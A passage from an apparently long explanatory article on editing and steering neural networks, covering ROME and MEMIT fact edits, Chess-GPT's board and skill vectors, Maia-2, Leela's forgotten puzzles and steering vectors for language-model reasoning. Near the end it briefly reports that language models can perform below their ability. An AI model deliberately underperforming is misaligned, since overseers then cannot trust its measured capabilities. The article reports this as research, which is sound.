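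LLaMA can work out most consequences of a new fact when the prompt states it, so a lack of reasoning ability can't explain most of ROME's failures. ROME also damages the model's other knowledge of the subject. After an edit, LLaMA wrongly answered about 60% of the unrelated questions about the same subject that it had previously answered correctly. The neighbourhood score doesn't measure this damage because it uses only questions about other subjects.

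The look-up table helps explain why an edit's expected consequences don't appear. ROME attaches the new location to the key for "Eiffel Tower". A prompt about "the famous tower in Paris" produces a different key, so the edit has little effect. The blog post *But is it really in Rome?* describes several such cases, mostly in GPT-2. After an edit that changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model still answered "French" if the prompt identified her by one of her films instead of her name. After an edit about cheese, its answers about "fromage" stayed the same, though some about cheddar and other cheeses changed.

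ROME's edits are too narrow when a prompt leaves out the subject's name, and often too broad when the prompt includes it. Cohen's group examined 200 of LLaMA's wrong answers after ROME edits and found that only about a fifth repeated the answer from before the edit. In another 45%, the model avoided answering, with words such as "unknown". The rest were wrong names or unrelated text.

### Implied facts and legal moves

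Checking legal moves after a board edit is a similar kind of test. It checks whether the network respects what follows from a piece's absence. In Karvonen's larger network, the edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5% to 92.0%. As a share of the possible improvement, that is

(92.0 − 40.5) / (100 − 40.5) ≈ 87%

Cohen and colleagues don't report how often the unedited LLaMA already gave the answers that an edit would make correct. If it never did, ROME achieved 31% to 40% of the possible improvement on the first three tests in the table; otherwise, it achieved less.

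Stating a fact in the prompt also has a counterpart in chess, the game record, from which the network works out where the pieces are. When the record and the board agree, 99.9% of the network's moves are legal. When the internal board is edited instead, the rate is about 8 percentage points lower. In LLaMA, editing a fact with ROME scores 29 points lower than stating it in the prompt. The two scales aren't equivalent, but the comparisons suggest that consequences follow more reliably from board edits than from fact edits.

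A likely reason is that the chess network keeps one representation of the current board, which later layers use to compute the next move. Removing a pawn from that representation therefore affects everything that depends on the board. A language model, by contrast, seems to store related facts separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

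The consequences of a factual edit are also less certain than those of a board edit. The rules of chess determine every legal move after the pawn is removed. Cohen's group considered only facts within two steps of the edit, and took them from Wikidata, a public database that may be incomplete or out of date. Some questions about the consequences have no right answer. *But is it really in Rome?* points out that nobody can say what "the famous tower in Paris" should refer to once the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

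Popular subjects have more facts connected to them, so editing a fact about one can have wider effects than deleting a pawn, which rarely changes as much. These edits also seem harder to carry through to the connected facts. For ROME on GPT-J, the score for logical consequences was 53.8% on random facts but only 5.5% on popular subjects.

Researchers are still working on the problem in 2026, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

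### Full answers and repeated edits

Even basic success rates are much lower in realistic use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to correct a model's wrong answers to ordinary questions by editing the model. Six editing methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

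Most of the gap comes from how researchers graded the answers. Earlier evaluations used *teacher forcing*, which gives the model the correct answer so far and has it predict only the next token, so an early mistake can't lead to others. These evaluations also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let an edited model finish its answer by itself, it correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, but then kept repeating his name.

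To measure the effect of cutting answers short, they edited an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with ROME and had another language model judge its answers. The success rate was 95.4% when they stopped each answer at the correct length and 47.8% when the model decided where to stop. Adding task instructions to the prompt raised the second figure to 55.6%, which suggests that some failures came from a prompt that didn't specify the form of the answer, rather than from the edit itself. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) raises similar doubts about how researchers score the damage edits do to other facts.

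Making many edits one after another is harder still. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate in Yang's experiments was 9.3% across all methods and three models. Most of that average came from one form of fine-tuning, which scored 40.5%. ROME and MEMIT never scored above 0.2%. GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, left unrelated facts intact, but only about 2% of its edits succeeded.

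This doesn't contradict MEMIT's success with 10,000 facts. Meng's group inserted all of those in one batch, and counted an edit as successful if the new answer was merely more probable than the old one. Yang's group tried different batch sizes on Llama 3 and also found that MEMIT did best when it made all the edits at once, though its success rate for 1,000 edits stayed below 30%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already found that successive edits to GPT-J steadily damage neighbouring facts. The model lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

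Board edits avoid this kind of build-up because they are temporary. When the researcher stops subtracting the vector, the network is exactly as it was before. But current tests of board edits resemble the older, more lenient tests of factual edits, because researchers grade only one move at a time.

### Changing what is true in the present context

A better counterpart to the board edit would change what a model represents as true in one conversation or story by editing its activations, not its weights. Cohen and colleagues mention 2023 work by Hernandez and colleagues that updates a model's internal representations while it runs.

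In another example, Chen and colleagues used probe directions to make Llama 2 answer as if the user had a different level of education. Like a board edit, this used a probe direction to change an unstated fact about the current situation, and the model's answers changed to fit. But GPT-4, which graded the answers, judged only their overall fit. It did not check for specific consequences of the user's education, or whether the model's other beliefs about the user stayed the same.

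Stories about objects in boxes would allow a stricter test, because the text determines where everything is. A researcher could edit the activations as if someone had removed the watch from Box 1, then ask about every box. Tang, Zhao and colleagues found that CodeLlama handles a removal by suppressing the object everywhere, so an edit that copied this mechanism would probably also wrongly remove the watch from any other box.

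Simple steering vectors also seem to work less well for knowledge than for traits. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) built contrastive steering vectors for 50 behaviours in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and an ordinary prompt 87.9. For impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and a prompt 89.1.

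Bas and Novak conclude that steering is poor at adding knowledge that isn't already active in the context. But playing Marie Curie convincingly requires many facts at once, which is more like setting up a whole chess position than deleting a pawn. Steered answers were also much less coherent, averaging 49.3 for coherence compared with about 88 for prompting, so general damage may explain part of the low score for the role. MEMIT shows that a vector can change a single fact if researchers search specifically for that vector. It is still uncertain whether simpler methods, such as averaging or probing, can find directions for facts that are as dependable as those for chess pieces.

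In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) warn that steering and weight editing can both be brittle, so switching from one to the other might not solve the problem.

### A harder test for the board

Adding the right vector to a language model's activations can clearly change the content of its answer, as it does in the chess models. In the chess models, the output is also consistent with what the change implies. This holds much less well for weight edits to language models, such as ROME's. Whether it holds for activation edits to facts in the current context still needs a test as thorough as Cohen's.

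However, board edits have never been tested this strictly either. Many moves are legal with or without the deleted piece, and Karvonen removes only pieces that the network is about to move, which excludes some of the deletions with the widest effects.

Suppose White's king is on e1, a white knight is on e2, and a black rook attacks down the otherwise empty e-file. The knight can't legally move, because that would expose the king, so the network will almost never move it. But deleting the knight would put the king in check and make most of White's previously legal moves illegal.

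These positions would make a good test of ripple effects in chess. The network would have to infer that the file is now open, that the king is in check, and that its next move must end the check. An edit that only made the network less likely to move the knight would not pass the test, since the knight already had no legal moves.

Chess-GPT may well do poorly, because it often ignores a check when the game record lacks the plus sign that marks one. The sign would be missing after this edit, since the knight still protects the king in the real game. If the network ignored the check, board edits would appear to work better than factual edits partly because their test was easier.

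## Did the skill vector make the chess model stronger, or stop it imitating weak players?

The skill vector is the difference between Chess-GPT's average activations in games by strong players and in games by weak players. It changes how well the model plays, whereas a board edit changes which position a chess network plays from. Karvonen built the vector from turns 25 to 35 only, but it worked throughout the game.

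The vector worked best when applied to the last five layers of the 16-layer network and the last four of the 8-layer one. This fits his hypothesis that an estimate of the players' skill influences the network's choice of move in its final layers, although he did not test every combination of layers and vector strengths.

### The win rates

Each network played 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level in each of six conditions. In three of them the game began from the normal starting position. In the other three it began after 20 random moves, which lead to positions unlike those in human games. The figures are win rates in percent:

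| Network | Start | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers | Normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers | Random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers | Random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The first two figures without the vector are higher than the 64% and 46% Karvonen found in earlier tests of the same networks. This is probably because he limited Stockfish to 100,000 positions per move in these tests, which gave it much less time to search.

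In games from the normal starting position, the vector raised the larger network's win rate by 2.7 percentage points. The sampling error on this difference is about ±1.8 points, so the gain is probably real, but it may be slightly inflated because the reported figure is from the best of the settings tried.

The often-quoted improvement of 2.6 times is 43.2 divided by 16.7, so it applies only to the larger network after random moves. From the normal start, the same calculation gives 1.04. The most it could give is 1.44, because the network already scores 69.6% there and would reach 100% by winning every game.

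Elo differences make the conditions easier to compare. If a player's score is p, its rating lead over the opponent is

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

By this formula, adding the vector raised the larger network by about 23 points in games from the normal start and by about 230 in games that began after 20 random moves. The smaller network gained about 36 and 155 points. In games from the normal start, subtracting the vector lowered each network by about 490 points. The figures for random starts are rough, because the random moves can leave one side winning before the network plays.

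Even with the vector, the larger network did much worse after random moves than it normally does without it. The share of the gap that the vector closed is

(43.2 − 16.7) / (69.6 − 16.7) ≈ 50%

For the smaller network it is 46%. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* leaves open whether the rest of the gap comes from a crude vector or a real weakness in unfamiliar positions. Part of the gap may be impossible to close, because random moves can decide a game in advance for either side, which pulls every player's score towards 50%.

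### Imitating a weak player

Chess-GPT was trained to predict the next character of a game rather than to win. A player who has just made 20 senseless moves is probably weak, so the most accurate prediction is another weak move. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* compares this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that answered nonsense questions with more nonsense. GPT-3 could identify such questions when the prompt included a way to flag them, so its usual answers understated its ability.

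To test this explanation, Karvonen applied his skill probe to 4,000 games with random starts, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. This is weaker support for the imitation account than it may seem, because he trained the probe only to tell weak players from strong ones in normal games. It has to label even a very strange game as one or the other.

The effect of the vector is better evidence. The vector is the difference between two averages, one from strong players' games and one from weak players' games. Both sets are normal games, so whatever they have in common cancels out, and the vector shouldn't work mainly by making a strange game look normal. The cancellation may be incomplete, because weak players' games may look a little more like random ones.

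A cleaner test would use openings in which both sides make obvious mistakes but the resulting position is equal. If the imitation account is right, the network should play worse after these openings than after sound ones, and adding the vector should remove much of the difference.

The account also has to explain why the vector does so little from the normal starting position. The average rating in the training games is 1,690, which Karvonen suggests is above the network's own ability. If so, the network already plays about as well as it can when it imitates a typical player, and steering it towards stronger players can't improve its play much.

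However, that comparison mixes two rating scales. The 1,690 is a Lichess rating, while his estimate of the network's strength depends on the Stockfish developers' figures. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured Stockfish's Lichess rating as 1,552 at level 1 and 1,842 at level 3. If the levels are evenly spaced, level 0 would be at about 1,400 and the larger Chess-GPT at about 1,550. This is still below 1,690, so the explanation holds, but by a smaller margin.

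The large drop when the vector is subtracted is harder to interpret. The network may be imitating weaker players, but almost any damage to it would also make it lose games. Karvonen required at least 98% of moves to stay legal. The larger network normally makes 99.8% legal moves, so the edited one could make up to ten times as many illegal moves and still meet this standard. Subtracting random vectors of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from damage, but he reports no such test for skill.

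### Stronger play without steering

A network can also outplay the people it learned from without any change to its activations. Zhang and colleagues trained networks the same size as the larger Chess-GPT on the same kind of game text, but left out players rated above a chosen limit. The networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500.

They did so only at a low sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, a network picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, while near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one.

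This helps because a network trained on many players learns the average of their choices:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y | x)

Here f_i(y | x) is the probability that player i makes move y in position x, and k is the number of players. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting, moves sampled from this average can't be better overall than the best player's. Always taking the most likely move can give better results than the best player. Suppose every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A network that samples from the average plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always takes the most likely move plays it every time. But if most of the players make the same mistake, the network that takes the most likely move will make it too.

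A third network, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in its training games. Another possibility is that networks of this size and design can't play much above 1,500. That would also fit the small effect Chess-GPT's skill vector had in games from the normal starting position.

These results suggest that the skill vector might also work by making the network's choices less random. That would improve its play whether or not the vector changed any estimate of the players' skill. Researchers could test this by having the network always play its most likely move, with and without the vector.

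### One network at eleven ratings

Chess-GPT has to infer how strong the players are, but Maia-2 receives their ratings as input. In a November 2026 study, Jiao and colleagues varied only the rating to find out why Maia-2 plays worse when the rating is low. The model might represent less of what matters on the board, or represent the same things but use them less in choosing moves.

They first selected positions in which Maia-2's predicted move changes only once as the rating rises, from a bad move to the best one. They also required the move predicted at the lowest rating to be a blunder. This left about 1.15 million positions.

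Linear probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate on average, where chance is 50%. For a typical concept, accuracy varied across the 11 ratings with a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. Losing this information is evidently not why Maia-2 plays badly at low ratings.

Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising, because its convolutional network processes the board before the model uses the players' ratings. Chess-GPT doesn't separate these steps, so a low estimate of the players' skill could in principle also affect how well it represents the board.

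Jiao and colleagues then tested whether Maia-2 could make better use of what it represents at low ratings. In one experiment, they retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activation into a score for each move and contains 8.2% of the parameters. In the other, they left the weights alone and used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with the relevant concept, then made those features between 2 and 20 times as strong. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move in positions that the researchers had not used for training:

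| Change to Maia-2 | Rating below 1200 | Rating 1800–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 89.4% |
| Random features strengthened | 16.3% | 89.4% |
| Relevant features strengthened | 42.7% | 90.7% |
| Output layer retrained | 82.8% | 91.2% |

Retraining could have taught the output layer to correct errors specific to low ratings. To check, Jiao and colleagues also trained the layer using only activations from the highest rating. Accuracy in the lowest band still reached 80.0%, so the activations at low ratings must contain most of what the output layer needs to choose the best move.

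The test positions were chosen so that Maia-2 finds the best move in all of them at its highest rating setting. The experiments can therefore test only whether steering recovers an ability the model already has, not whether it adds a new one. The selection also lowers the starting accuracy of 14.4%, because the band below 1200 combines two rating settings and the chosen positions are all ones Maia-2 gets wrong at the lower setting.

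The improvements also depend on knowing which concept matters in each position. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts and tested each layer on positions where the best move deals with its concept. If the concept is a threat to a piece on one square, the layer could do well largely by favouring moves that rescue or defend that piece.

Jiao and colleagues tried these layers on positions involving other concepts, where they did worse on average than the original layer in every band except the lowest. They take this as evidence that retraining makes Maia-2 act on specific knowledge instead of playing better in general. This result also means that nobody could use one of these layers for a whole game. The same limitation applies to the strengthened features, which they chose separately for each concept. Chess-GPT's skill vector is cruder but more general,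 since the same vector works in every position.

Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models work this way. They say a useful test would need a reliable way to set a language model's level of proficiency and a separate measure of its knowledge.

### Solutions that Leela finds and then drops

Leela never learned to imitate human players, but its network also fails to play good moves it has found. Jenner and colleagues showed that the network looks ahead. In puzzles the network solves, a simple probe of its activations can predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

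Sandmann and colleagues used an extended version of the *logit lens* to examine which move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. The logit lens feeds an intermediate activation directly to the output stage, skipping the later layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, the correct move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not at the end. The solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

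The look-ahead still seems to work in these puzzles. Probes could read the move two turns ahead with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the kind of move the network favours changes in the late layers. Sandmann and colleagues measured this with scores from an old version of Stockfish, including one for the opponent's threats, and found that the late layers put more weight on safety.

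They then steered against this preference. For each score, they calculated the direction in activation space that would most increase the network's preference for moves that improve that score. The best result came from pushing the second-to-last layer's activations away from the direction for reducing the opponent's threats. The push was half as long as an average activation, and they applied it to all 64 squares.

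On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering gained the network 519 solutions and lost it 129, raising its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. The unsteered network fails every puzzle in that set, so the 71.7% can't include any losses.

Random vectors helped much less. In another test, Sandmann and colleagues steered at one of the first layers and tracked the correct move through the rest of the network. For the forgotten puzzles that steering recovered, about three-quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer. Steering seems to have stopped that layer from rejecting the correct move, rather than helping earlier layers find it.

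But many of the gains weren't forgotten puzzles. In the general set, steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. If F is the number of forgotten puzzles and N the number that no layer had solved, then

F + N ≈ 1,140

0.624F + 0.344N ≈ 519

This gives about 450 forgotten puzzles and 690 that no layer had solved. Steering therefore solved roughly 280 of the forgotten puzzles and 240 of the others, so nearly half the gains were solutions that had not been the network's top choice at any layer.

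These could be new abilities, but simpler explanations are possible. The correct move may have ranked a close second at every layer, or an earlier layer may have represented it in a form that the logit lens can't decode. Puzzles also tend to reward sacrifices, so a network that plays them more often would solve more puzzles without evaluating positions any better.

Sandmann and colleagues tested steering only on puzzles, so whether it would help Leela in ordinary games is uncertain. When they had the network play whole games using the move choices from its second-to-last layer, it was about 600 Elo points weaker than the full network, so the final layer helps far more than it hurts overall.

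Leela and Chess-GPT also fail for different reasons. Chess-GPT may be doing what its training rewards when it plays badly after random moves. Leela's safe moves on the forgotten puzzles, however, were mistakes by the standard of its own training. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on those puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average.

### Recovering an ability or adding one

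Steering *recovers* an ability if the network, with the same weights, can perform as well without steering under some other condition, such as a normal opening, a higher rating setting or a lower temperature. Steering *adds* an ability if the steered network can do something that the unsteered network can't do under any condition. Addition is hard to prove because nobody can test every condition, but the steered network should at least exceed the unsteered network's best known performance.

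By this test, most of the evidence suggests that steering recovers skill the model already had. Steered Chess-GPT still plays well below its normal level after random moves, and Maia-2 solves all of the test positions without steering when set to its highest rating. Leela's forgotten puzzles also suggest recovery, because the correct move was already the top choice at an earlier layer.

Apart from the Leela puzzles that no layer had solved, the only result that might show added ability is Chess-GPT's small improvement from the normal starting position. Recovery of existing ability can explain this too. Even in a normal game, Chess-GPT predicts the moves of ordinary players, who make mistakes that it may be able to avoid. A vector that makes it predict fewer of these mistakes would improve its results without adding to what it can do.

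The vector's small size is another reason to think it recovers skill the model already had. In the larger network, it consists of 512 numbers in each of five layers, 2,560 in total, and these are the same in every position. They come from averages of the network's own activations, so they can't contain the right reply to a particular threat. The vector can only change how the network's existing computations combine. This doesn't completely rule out a new ability, because adding the same vector in every position might produce a useful combination that no ordinary game would.

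The networks trained by Zhang and colleagues would allow a more direct test. One learned only from players rated up to 1,000 but plays at about 1,500 at low temperature. Researchers could build a skill vector from the strongest and weakest players in its training data and add it at low temperature. If the network still played at about 1,500, the vector would be another way to reach the same limit. A rating well above that would be the first good evidence that a skill vector can add ability.

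## Can a steering vector raise a language model's ability?

Nobody appears to have tried the direct counterpart of Karvonen's skill vector, a vector built from the writing of experts and novices. Researchers have instead built vectors from worked examples, from solved and failed problems, and from training that rewards correct answers. Some of these vectors raise test scores by 50 points or more, but mostly in models that were performing well below their ability.

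### Vectors that carry a task

Given only "hot:", a language model has no way to know that it should answer "cold". The usual remedy is to put a few examples first, such as "big: small" and "early: late". Task vectors and function vectors are attempts to replace those examples. A *task vector* is the activation at one layer when the model reads a prompt with examples. A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads over many such prompts. The researcher then gives the model a prompt without examples and changes its activation h at one layer:

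h′ = αh + λv

For a task vector, α is 0 and λ is 1, so v replaces the activation. For a function vector, α is 1, so the model keeps its own activation and λ sets how strongly v is added.

Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each steered model's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five examples in the prompt. With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of that accuracy in 20% of the combinations of model and task. Trying different strengths and numbers of attention heads raised that share to 52%. Task vectors reached the 90% mark in 35% of combinations, although they worked fairly well in all seven of the larger models tested (13 billion parameters and up).

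Even these figures are optimistic, because they come from the best of many settings. For a model with 32 layers, the search covers 8 strengths, 8 head counts and all 32 layers, or 2,048 combinations, each scored on 50 word pairs. After this search, function vectors fully matched the five-example prompt in 28% of cases, and some of those matches are probably due to luck.

A working task vector changes which task the model performs, not how well it can perform it. A model that answers "cold" to "hot" after five examples of antonyms could already produce the antonym. The skill vector may do something similar for Chess-GPT after random moves, which misleadingly suggest that weak play should follow.

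### Vectors from solved and failed problems

*Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich, 2025) cites Karvonen's work as a precedent and comes closest to his method. It contrasts a model's activations on problems the model solved with those on problems it failed, or on strings of random letters. The paper also considers asking the model for wrong answers, but this made a poor contrast because following that instruction may itself require good reasoning.

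They took the direction along which the contrasts varied most and added it at the middle layer. This made two small Pythia models slightly better at choosing the right name to finish a sentence. It also improved Mistral-7B-Instruct on simple deductions and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. GSM8K accuracy rose and fell unevenly as the steering strength changed, so part of the best result may be chance.

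The steering strength that worked best on GSM8K was negative. Højer and colleagues' method leaves the sign of the direction arbitrary, so this doesn't necessarily mean that pushing the model towards failure helped. Researchers using the method have to try both signs, whereas Karvonen could predict which sign would improve play. More encouragingly, a vector built from the deduction problems raised the GSM8K score almost as much as the one built from GSM8K. The Pythia models couldn't do either of the harder tasks adequately, and Højer and colleagues didn't expect a vector made from a model's own activations to change that.

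Steering can fail even when exact labels are available. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with only 3 million parameters on a puzzle about combining six numbers to reach a target. A program can check after every step whether the target is still reachable, so the labels are exact. By the end of a solution, linear probes predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of about 0.94. Yet steering along the probes' directions didn't consistently improve results, nor did steering with difference-of-means vectors or vectors trained to make correct answers more likely. The best settings corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 or 4 correct answers wrong.

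Like the chess networks, the puzzle model is small, specialized and easy to grade, so those properties can't be enough to make a skill vector work. The results may differ because Chess-GPT was trained on games by players of very different strengths, while the puzzle model was trained on a search program's solutions and so may have no range of skill to imitate.

### Vectors trained to produce right answers

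Much larger gains come from vectors that researchers train. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one vector at the end of every layer and left all the original weights alone. They adjusted the vectors by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer written inside a marked box. For comparison, they used the same method to train all the weights. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.63% before training, 73.84% with the vectors and 78.91% with full training. The vectors therefore closed

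(73.84 − 0.63) / (78.91 − 0.63) ≈ 94%

of the gap. Across four models on GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the share ranged from 80% to 116% when training and test problems came from the same set.

The starting score of 0.63% greatly understates what the model can do. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 51.9% for the same model on GSM8K, using a different prompt and a language model as the grader. Many of the answers that Sinii and colleagues counted as wrong may have been correct but lacked the box. Measured from 51.9%, the vectors' gain would be about 22 points instead of 73, which is still large.

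Sinii and colleagues conclude that the model already had the reasoning skills and training only amplified them, but they reach this conclusion by assuming that a steering vector can't create new features. This assumption is safer for the chess vector, which consists of 2,560 numbers that Karvonen obtained by averaging, than for the Qwen2.5 vectors. Those contain 43,008 numbers (1,536 in each of 28 layers), which training fitted to thousands of problems with known answers.

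A follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), examined what such vectors do by training a vector at one layer at a time. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap to full training, averaged over six math benchmarks. It worked mainly by making the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", and adding it worked better than the vector when the model always chose its most likely token.

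Vectors at earlier layers had effects that a single word doesn't explain. None of them matched the full set of vectors under ordinary random sampling, but several did when the model always chose its most likely token. So part of the full set's advantage may come from making the model's choices less random, which could also explain the chess skill vector's effect.

### Steering at the right moments

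Venhoff and colleagues studied what a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, has learned that its base model lacks. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they trained a vector to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token.

The steered system runs both models on the same text and outputs the next token if they predict the same one. When they disagree, the reasoning model's activation determines which vector to add to the base model, and a small network sets the vector's strength.

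Steering closed an average of 76% of the accuracy gap between four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning and their base models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. On two sets of harder problems from MATH, steering closed only 49% to 60% of the gap for the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, compared with 83% to 107% for those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. The smaller models had smaller gaps to close.

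The method closed only about a tenth of the gap for reasoning models trained to copy a stronger model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while copying also teaches it new ones. They concede that a weakness in how they trained the vectors could instead explain the low figure.

Steering changed only about 5% to 12% of tokens in the models trained by reinforcement learning, but its timing and content mattered. In tests on two of these models, choosing the kind of reasoning at random cut the share of the gap recovered from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Random vectors made the base model worse. Steering at random positions harmed the smaller model and recovered 28% of the gap for the larger one.

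The base model therefore improves only with a stronger model running alongside it. The chess equivalent would be a stronger network choosing a vector for Chess-GPT whenever their top moves differed. Karvonen's vector is the same on every move, so no stronger network has to choose it. Some newer methods try to do without the stronger model. *RealControlBench* (2026) describes one, RISER, which trains a small network to choose and combine reasoning vectors for each input.

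### Steering against a good prompt

The simplest way to make a model reason is to tell it to work step by step, which researchers call a chain-of-thought prompt. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, compared activations under this prompt with those under an instruction to answer directly. With a sparse autoencoder, they found features that differed between the two, then strengthened one or a few of them at the first token of the answer only. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent:

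| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 92.8 |

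Steering greatly improved direct answers, but only one of the six models did better with steering than with the chain-of-thought prompt, and by less than a point. The steered models also wrote out some of their working. The smaller Llama's average answer grew from 17 tokens to 83, compared with 234 under the chain-of-thought prompt. A plain difference of averages, the kind of vector Karvonen used, did worse than the selected features in every model and failed completely in some.

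The same features did little for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices, where the effect ranged from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 3. Without steering, five of the six models scored 27% to 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they may have had little ability for steering to recover. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar failure with a different choice of features. Strengthening each of three supposed reasoning features in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lowered its GPQA score from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, and never improved its score on AIME, a difficult math competition.

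Steering can work better than a chain-of-thought prompt when the problem is a specific bias. Language models often judge a logical argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), chain-of-thought prompting scored 12% to 64% lower than steering on a test of this bias. *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) found that steering helped much less broadly. Removing a direction for believability raised a Qwen3 model's score to 100%, but only when the examples used to find the direction matched the test. Llama 2 answered "no" to every argument, and no steering helped it.

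### Experts and novices

A prompt such as "You are an expert in math" is the easiest way to ask a language model for more skill. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tried expert prompts on nine models and 27 tasks with known answers. The prompts improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The gains were small. Each step towards a more specialized expert added an average of 0.8 percentage points. Each step up in education added 0.7, or about 3.5 points over the six levels from "uneducated" to graduate. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, could lower accuracy by almost 30 points.

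*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert prompts cut accuracy by about a third in one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Random prompts lowered accuracy about as much, so the claim of expertise may not have been the cause. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that, across 1,140 open-ended questions, expert prompts made answers show deeper expertise but also made them less clear.

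Maia-2's rating input is the closest chess equivalent of an expert prompt, and it has a much stronger effect. A likely reason is that every game Maia-2 trained on included the players' ratings. Ordinary text rarely states how competent its writer is, so a language model has less opportunity to learn what the word "expert" implies about the text that follows.

Steering can also set a model's role. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) describes earlier work that built role vectors from a model's activations to produce role-specific behavior. That behavior does not necessarily include more correct answers.

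It is unclear whether a language model that gives worse answers when playing a novice still represents the better ones, as Maia-2 does at low ratings. Most models in the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues hardly responded to a stated level of education, but in the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy tended to rise with education in 51% to 88% of tasks. Jiao and colleagues cite evidence that language models playing novices may keep using expert reasoning, and it is well established that language models can perform below their ability. Neither finding shows what happens to the relevant knowledge inside the model. To find out, researchers could ask a model to answer the same questions as a novice and as an expert, and train probes to detect the relevant facts in both cases.

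### How this compares with the skill vector

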